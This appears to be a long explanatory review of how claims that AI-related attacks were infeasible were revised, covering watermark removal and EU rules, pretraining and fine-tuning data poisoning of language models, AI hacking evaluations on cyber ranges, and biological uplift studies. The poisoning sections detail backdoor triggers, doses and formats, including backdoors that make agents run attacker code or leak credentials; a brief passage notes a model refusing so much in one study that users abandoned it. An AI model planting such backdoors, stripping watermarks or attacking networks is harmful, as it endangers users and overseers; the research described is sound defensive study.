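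The numbers support this argument when watermarking is compared with software that looks for signs of AI generation without relying on a watermark. Fernandez and colleagues cite a leading detector of this kind that found half of generated images while wrongly flagging one ordinary image in a hundred. A platform that received a billion ordinary images a day would wrongly flag ten million of them. With their watermark, at the threshold in the table above, it would wrongly flag about one. The watermark could also discourage repeat offenders. If a provider gives each of 100,000 users a different signature, it can trace 40% of pictures that have been through the combined crop, brightening and compression. If a user posts three such pictures, the chance of tracing at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

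How much content the marks would label is harder to say, because it depends on how often people post AI output unaltered, which none of these experiments measured, and on how many generators add a mark. When developers publish a generator's code, a user may be able to switch off the watermark. Fernandez and colleagues note that this took a one-line change in the open version of Stable Diffusion. Hosted services can have gaps too. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, several older Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably mark their text if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

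A teacher or editor who finds no watermark in a text cannot conclude that Claude didn't write it. According to Anthropic, a text from Claude may carry no detectable mark because it is too short or because somebody paraphrased, translated or heavily edited it. Finding a mark doesn't prove that Claude composed the text either, since a person may have written it and asked Claude to translate it.

### A legal duty to be robust

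Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The methods of marking and detection must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other providers' systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for the type of content, the cost and what the field accepts as good current practice. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

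In July, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines explaining the four requirements. They define robustness as the ability to identify AI content under varying conditions, "covering both common alterations and adversarial attacks". The guidelines do not oblige providers to use techniques that are still experimental or not yet developed. Without that limit, the definition would require something close to the strong watermark that Zhang and colleagues proved impossible under their assumptions. Providers must keep up as accepted practice improves, but they can comply by using a watermark that a skilled attacker can remove, provided that no feasible and accepted method would do better at a reasonable cost.

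The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies may sign to help demonstrate compliance, acknowledges that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements. For images, audio and video, it generally asks for both a digitally signed label in the file's metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content. A screenshot discards the label but may leave the watermark, and redrawing the picture can destroy the watermark. The news industry's standards body IPTC (2026) notes that signatories must also forbid users from deliberately removing the metadata. This will deter some people but won't make the label harder to remove.

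Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark. The Code requires one on free-form text longer than 200 tokens but acknowledges that it may be less reliable on such text than on very long text. In the worked example, a passage of about 200 tokens was easy to identify until somebody paraphrased it.

Providers must also make detection available, but anyone who can query a detector freely can keep editing until it no longer finds the mark. For text, the Code lets providers restrict access to verified expert users. The stated reason is that text watermarks are less reliable, but the restriction also makes it harder for attackers to check whether their edits have removed the mark. Anthropic currently offers its text detector to eligible groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses.

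Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that providers will at first rely on their own internal testing because no common benchmarks for robustness have emerged yet. Under the Code, national authorities can review those tests. A provider that tests only crops and compression will cover the common alterations in the Commission's definition but learn very little about adversarial attacks.

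## Training-data poisoning said to need a share of the data

The attacks described so far start from a finished model or its output. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, by slipping text into a developer's training data. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, and then does something the attacker chose. Someone who doesn't know the trigger will seldom find a backdoor through ordinary testing. If the bank's assistant had one, the two testers could have sent all 2,000 messages without setting it off.

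Language models are exposed to poisoning because developers first train them on huge amounts of text from the public web, a stage called pretraining. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) described two ways to plant text in this data. An attacker can buy an expired web domain that a published dataset still points to, or edit a Wikipedia article just before the scheduled snapshot that dataset makers copy, leaving moderators too little time to undo the edit. Researchers therefore had good reason to think that someone could plant text, but they knew much less about how much text an attack would take.

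### A budget set as a percentage

Studies of pretraining poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set it at 0.1%, which is a billion tokens in every trillion. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on poisoned text and then turned them into chatbots with clean data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the clean training, but the fourth, a backdoor meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, did not.

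A fixed percentage means more text for a larger model, because developers train larger models on more data. A common rule, known as Chinchilla-optimal, is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 12 million. A model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% is 260 million. If attackers really needed a percentage, the largest models would be the safest, since hardly anyone could plant that much. Anthropic later wrote that such experiments involved volumes of poisoned text that "would likely never exist in reality". (Zhang and colleagues disagreed at the time. They estimated that an attacker could poison 0.27% of one real training set through Wikipedia alone.)

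Some theory also suggested that poisoning needs a share of the data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples for a task, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. That limit rises in proportion to N, but it applies to the best possible defence, and ordinary training might tolerate far fewer poisoned examples.

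The 2024 experiments could not show whether attackers need a share of the data or a fixed amount. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens, and the results would have been the same either way. Their gibberish attack, which makes a model produce nonsense after the trigger, also worked at 0.001%, or a million tokens. Nobody had checked whether a million tokens would still be enough in a training set many times larger.

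### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether poisoning requires a share of the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens.

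Each model continued 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. The backdoor's effect was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations, which is higher when text is less predictable. At a rise of 50, the text was already visibly garbled. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The old budget of 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens, more than 600 times as much. For the smallest model, trained on its usual 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035%. The share that was enough fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of documents stayed the same.

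The larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out a real dilution effect. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. They also taught Pythia 6.9B, a partly trained open model, to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

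The same held for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Here the backdoor was a harmful one. Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse dangerous requests unless they came with the trigger. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

In this formula, n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples in it. The number needed for 80% success grows extremely slowly with the data, from about 30 when n is 1,000 to about 34 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well. The number needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number rose from 20 to 90.

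The claim that attackers need a share of the data is refuted as stated for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. This reversal differs from the earlier ones because no one had tried and failed to poison large models with small doses. Large models had appeared safe because researchers measured poison as a percentage of the data. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the 2025 International AI Safety Report cited the result as undermining the intuition that larger datasets dilute poison.

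The share of corrupted data can still be the right measure for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text as the corrupted share of its training data rises. The attack it studies has no trigger, and the corrupted text competes directly with clean text on the same task. Clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, which may be why adding more of it barely weakens the backdoor.

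### Harmful behaviour needs a larger dose

Producing gibberish is easy to learn and does little harm. When Anthropic announced the result, it said the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more dangerous behaviour. Work published in 2026 has partly answered the doubt about more dangerous behaviour.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in agents that run commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through three further stages of clean training. The table shows how often the attack worked after the last stage, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. A test prompt counts as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command.

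| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | Not tested |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0% | Not tested | 20.8% | Not tested |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% | 20.0% |

The figure of 250 does not carry over to this attack. With a different trigger, 250 documents also had no effect on the 4-billion-parameter model. The comparison is a little unfair because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so it takes roughly 2,000 of them to match the amount of text in Souly's 250. But even 2,500 had almost no effect.

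In the 50,000 column, the attack did much worse on the largest training set than on the middle one, but the results are too noisy to treat this as a sign of dilution. Each entry is a single run, and three runs of the largest model with about 500,000 documents ended anywhere from 3.8% to 20.0%. So Hu and colleagues show that a harmful backdoor can need a far larger dose, but not whether that dose grows with the training set.

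In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters, though in fine-tuning and with an attacker who publishes the model. The backdoor made an agent send the user's credentials to the attacker once the system date reached a chosen year. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and even 750 failed when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with their share of the data. The test was narrower than Souly's fine-tuning experiments, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold rather than a hundredfold.

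The share of poisoned data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden, because an agent that leaks credentials without the trigger is much easier to catch. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 models had a misfire rate that low.

A simpler backdoor in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) began working somewhere between 640 and 832 poisoned examples. Each of these experiments has its own threshold, so "near-constant" means that the threshold for a given attack changes little as clean data is added, not that 250 documents are enough for every attack.

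### What later training removes

A backdoor planted in pretraining does little for an attacker if it disappears before release. Souly and colleagues did not show that theirs would survive realistic later training, and some of their results suggest that it might not. Further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor. When they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost vanished. But this training targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer might not know which behaviour to train against.

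Hu and colleagues have now shown that a harmful backdoor can survive clean training. They used about 500,000 poisoned documents and a trigger that could occur naturally in the names of a victim's folders. After all the clean training, the attack worked on 92.7% of test prompts with 32 tries at each, and on 50.9% with a single try. The poisoned agent did as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary tasks.

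Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded 92.7% of the time when they wrote the poisoned documents as ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, but only 3.2% of the time when they wrote them as sample conversations, the format Zhang and colleagues had used in 2024. The 2024 finding that a jailbreak backdoor does not survive safety training may therefore be partly due to a weak attack, although nobody has retested that backdoor with the newer format.

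The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. With the same poison and the same 100 billion tokens, Hu's attack worked on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern after fine-tuning, for an attack without a trigger that tried to make models favour one brand over another. At the highest dose, the attack shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest and largest models before fine-tuning, but afterwards 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. An opinion that shows up in ordinary conversation may be easier to correct through fine-tuning than behaviour that needs a trigger. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the effect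 of scale remains uncertain.

### Getting the text into the data

Anthropic argued that the new result would not help attackers much, because their main difficulty had always been getting any text into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer.

Graf and colleagues estimated how hard this is for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled pages. In simulations, the software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and a standard set of filters then let through 5.5% of the pages that carried them. Multiplying the three gives

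0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about one page in 750. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it feasible with automated posting. They did not post on real sites, where protection against bots could lower the odds, and they tested only one developer's filters.

Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of pages, 190,000 attempts would be far too few. Hu's strongest result used half a million documents, which would take more than 370 million attempts at the same odds, so comment sections are a poor route for that attack.

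Developers can also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed the gibberish poison, the kind that had worked with 250 documents. But about two thirds of the false claims meant to shift a model's beliefs survived with their meaning intact.

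## AI systems said to be poor at hacking

When an attacker uses an AI system as a tool, the evidence that the attack is infeasible is usually a low test score. Early hacking tests made it hard to tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers had failed to bring it out.

In *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of tests from Meta, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) measured whether language models could exploit flaws in software. They randomly generated programs of about 100 lines, planted a flaw in each, and asked the model for an input that would trigger it. Because the programs were new, no model could have memorised the answers. A score of 1.0 meant the model had passed, and a lower score meant it had partly succeeded. Most models did not fully solve the tests, although those that were better at programming scored higher.

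### One answer and no room to think

Glazunov and Brand (2024) work at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. They quoted the conclusion of Bhatt and colleagues that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", and objected to how the tests posed the problem. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with only the finished input. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program or correct an input that almost worked. Human researchers, by contrast, guess, test the guess and try again.

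Glazunov and Brand built Naptime, which lets a model work in the same way. It gives the model a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter for exact calculations, and a debugger that shows what the program does with a given input. A separate program checks each answer. The model gets up to 16 steps per try, and the researchers ran as many as 20 independent tries.

The table shows the results for buffer overflows, in which an input is too long for the memory set aside for it and overwrites neighbouring data.

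| Setup | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 try | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Original prompt, 20 tries | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Naptime, 1 try | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Naptime, 10 tries | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Naptime, 20 tries | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Bhatt and colleagues had given GPT-4 Turbo 0.05, and the low score was easy to reproduce. Repeating the test did little to raise it, because every success with the original prompt was partial and scored 0.50. Most of the improvement came from the tools, but only for a model good enough to use them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, reached only 0.26 after 20 tries. The original prompt had never mentioned a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, its score rose to 0.72.

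On a second group of tests, for more advanced memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 tries, but part of that rise had nothing to do with the model's skill. Glazunov and Brand had added a tool that makes a program crash reliably when it misuses memory, and this alone doubled the single-try score to 0.32. They then found that many of the generated programs had an unintended easy solution, because they crashed on any unexpected character. With that shortcut removed, the 0.76 fell to 0.55. The fair comparison is with the original prompt, which scored 0.32 under the same conditions, also with 20 tries.

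One of the models that Bhatt and colleagues had tested did well on the benchmark's buffer overflow tests, so for buffer overflows the claim that these models could not do well is false as stated. Glazunov and Brand more or less agreed with Bhatt and colleagues' claim about disruption, however. They wrote that solving isolated puzzles, each with a guaranteed flaw, is far from real security research, and that the tools needed substantial progress before they could affect researchers' daily work.

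That caution was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it was out of date in less than two years. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects reports from companies that had used Claude Mythos Preview on their own code. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that the leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Bhatt and colleagues had limited their conclusion to models "in their present states", and without that qualification it soon became false.

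### Scores that depend on the budget

Naptime's best results came from more tries and more steps, so it is unclear when an evaluator can reasonably stop. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on each task, far more than most evaluators allow. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

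Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, T:

success rate ≈ a + b · log₂ T

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would report that the model nearly always fails. Yet a run under the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

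Ending test runs early used to be reasonable. Older models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes, so a longer run mostly cost more money. AISI dates the change to about November 2025, when new models began to make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. After that, the old limits made for a weaker test, because they stopped models that could have made more progress.

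The pattern may not hold outside hacking. AISI cites results from METR, another evaluator, that suggest it fails for some software engineering tasks. Under the same rule, each further gain costs twice as much as the last, so certainty is expensive. Irregular addresses this by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. At $10 a run, a model that succeeds 30% of the time costs an attacker about $33 per success. This figure usually falls as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong. An evaluator who has found the lowest cost per success can at least say what an attack costs, even if a larger budget would produce a few more successes.

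### Networks that nobody defended

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into one system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time in tests from April 2026. It also reports tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to chain many such steps together.

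The Last Ones, a cyber range, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Someone who ran only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of reporting that the model could not finish. The model's performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

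Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. This caution proved justified within about two months, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Developers often keep training a model after evaluators first test it, so a negative finding can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

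AISI also tracks the length of task that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

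By then the test had too few hard tasks. Only six were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so within a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI had kept low to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length for them. The test could no longer set an upper limit on a model's ability, and evaluators disagree about whether any test can.

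The ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but that AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### A hardened network

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted route for the model to find, so there was no guarantee that anyone could get in.

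AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

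The models started with a connection to the network and no passwords, and their only objective was to take control of the research section. They formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do anything like this on its earlier ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes considerable limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No person or AI system was responding to alerts. One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services directly, although the designers had meant them to break into outer machines first. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company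 today.

Given these limits, one can still argue that an AI system cannot yet get past a well-run security team, but it is much harder to argue that AI can break into only those networks with obvious holes. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt, but AISI notes that better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve on its results.

### What happened to two years of review

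People had searched for attacks on HAWK and found none. *Beyond LWE* (2026) records that NIST admitted the signature scheme to the third round of its competition in May 2026. Anthropic published its attack on the scheme two months later.

HAWK rests on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem is to find the shortest step from one point of the grid to another. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives the attack's exact form. For a version of HAWK with size n, an attacker can recover the key by solving a manageable number of shortest-step problems in dimension

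d ≤ n/2 + 1

The usual estimate is that each one takes about 2^(0.292d) steps, where d is the dimension. For HAWK-256, d is at most 129, which gives the figure of about 2^38 steps. Because d is in the exponent, lowering it reduces the number of steps exponentially.

HAWK's two years of review were also less thorough than they sound. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) points out that HAWK depends on two fairly new variants of the standard lattice problems, which cryptographers had studied less than the problems behind its rivals. *Beyond LWE* adds that the attack exploits extra algebraic structure in HAWK, does not affect the general problem, and does not apply to Falcon, a related scheme. The public record gave the length of the review but little indication of how many people had examined the part that broke.

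Wetmore (2026), writing for the security company Entrust in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, calls the episode encouraging because the evaluation process worked. This is partly right, since NIST publishes candidate schemes so that outsiders will attack them, and an outsider did so before anyone had deployed HAWK. But NIST had already advanced HAWK to the third round, and the attack came when it did because a company chose to pay for the search.

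### When searching becomes cheap

How much a record of failed attacks tells us depends on how thorough the searches were. HAWK's record showed what a limited number of specialists could find in the time they could spare. That made it a fair guide to what other specialists would find, but a poor one to what someone could find by paying for weeks of expert-level work at once.

The software library curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and according to Epoch AI its maintainers had already run several AI tools over the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. In this case past scrutiny was still good evidence of security, probably because some of it came from tools similar to Mythos Preview. Defenders can buy the same cheap search as attackers, and if a system survives it, that is further evidence that the system is secure.

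Even when AI can search for attacks quickly, checking the results can take a long time. The Hacker News reports that two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that one of the company's two cryptographic results was correct. An attack on a network is much quicker to check, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Past scrutiny should therefore lose its value as evidence of security fastest where a program can check by itself whether an attack succeeded.

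Automated search also misses some attacks that researchers find. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released in July 2026, tested five models on published schemes. They broke 65% to 86% of the easier group and six to 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one. One target was AIMer, a winner of South Korea's competition for quantum-resistant cryptography. Researchers had published a clever attack on AIMer too recently for the models to have seen it, and *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) reports that no model rediscovered it. The models all found the same elementary attack, which worked with plenty of data but failed with little.

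For defences of AI models, the closest evidence is an automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025, which did nearly as well as the best individual human. Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that nobody could automate the testing of image defences now looks less secure. But the 2025 search attacked chatbots by trial and error, whereas Tramèr's team studied how each defence worked and designed an attack to fit it, which is harder to automate.

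### Whether the abilities are overstated

In the spring of 2026, some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating about Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that part of the disagreement came from a mix-up, because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several of the benchmarks, which hid the difference between them.

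Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the released version was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw that someone has already described to it. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding.

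The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes an outside test with a similar result. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6. At likely prices, however, a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often did as well or better for less money. Mythos Preview also did poorly on some tests of judgement.

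The sceptics made a good case against one model's lead in finding flaws, but not against the abilities themselves. Defenders are no safer if a cheaper model can get the same result with a longer run. The lack of a catastrophe is also weak evidence against those abilities, at least for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had given only about 50 companies access to it.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

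Criminals and spies did start using AI agents that autumn. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* reported that suppliers were fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

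*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) view that attackers were using security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the agency, the AI agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

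A week after that, AISI published the Zero Energy results, and the NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The post is compatible with the agency's November statement, which described what attackers had done, mostly with tools that anyone could get. Zero Energy showed what the best models could do with their safeguards off. Attackers with easy targets have little reason to invent anything, so the lack of novel attacks is better evidence of how many easy targets remain than of what the models can do.

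How long the difference lasts depends partly on open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. In 2025 these models trailed the leading ones on hacking tests by 6 to 10 months, and AISI later found that the gap had narrowed. AISI warns that this narrowing does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps. If they do so after 6 to 10 months, then between May and September 2027 an open-weight model could do what GPT-6.2 Astra did.

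## Studies that found no AI help toward biological weapons

An evaluator can test whether a model can break into a simulated network. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test with a biological weapon, so researchers measure whether people with an AI system do better at related work than people with only the internet. They call the difference uplift. A negative finding means that the two groups performed about equally. That can happen because the AI did not help, or because the study was too small or too noisy to show that it did.

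### Two studies from early 2024

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested two language models from the summer of 2023 for RAND, a US policy research organisation. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups. Each team had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for an attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four of them judged the biology (b) and four the practical operation (o), and the researchers combined the two scores:

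viability = √(b × o)

A plan that scores 8 on one half and 2 on the other gets a 4 overall, while a plan that scores 5 on both gets a 5, because an attack needs both halves to work.

The plans scored an average of 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). But the results are also compatible with real effects ranging from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, based on a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores.

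The scores depended on more than the models' knowledge. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users mostly went back to searching the web, so for those teams the study tested the model's refusals as much as its knowledge. Mouton and colleagues also thought that a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a model. They added a team of experienced jailbreakers, which wrote the highest-scoring plan, but judging by the chat logs, it seems to have done so mainly because its members read academic papers carefully.

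OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 biology PhDs who had laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Participants had up to five hours to write answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who did not know which answers had involved GPT-4 scored them from 1 to 10. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, which avoided one of the problems with the RAND study.

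GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. OpenAI reported that these differences were not statistically significant, but that finding depended on a correction for running many tests. Researchers who run many tests will get some significant results by luck, so they often divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each p-value has to be below 0.5%. OpenAI made this correction because it had compared several kinds of score on every task. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had assessed only total accuracy.

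Neither study had a positive control, which would have been a third group given help that was certain to be useful, such as a specialist to consult. That group's results would have shown whether the scores could measure the effect of useful help.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Neither RAND's nor OpenAI's results were statistically significant, but the two organisations drew different conclusions from them. RAND's summary states that using existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning one was beyond what the models could help with. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives at most a mild uplift and may help experts find dangerous information. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that both studies were too limited to be conclusive.

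The word "measurably" in RAND's summary is accurate but easy to misread, because a study with 12 teams could have detected only a very large change. The scores gave Mouton and colleagues better evidence for their conclusion, since no team, with or without a model, wrote a plan that the experts rated satisfactory. So the models of 2023 did not turn part-time researchers into competent attack planners, but they may still have helped.

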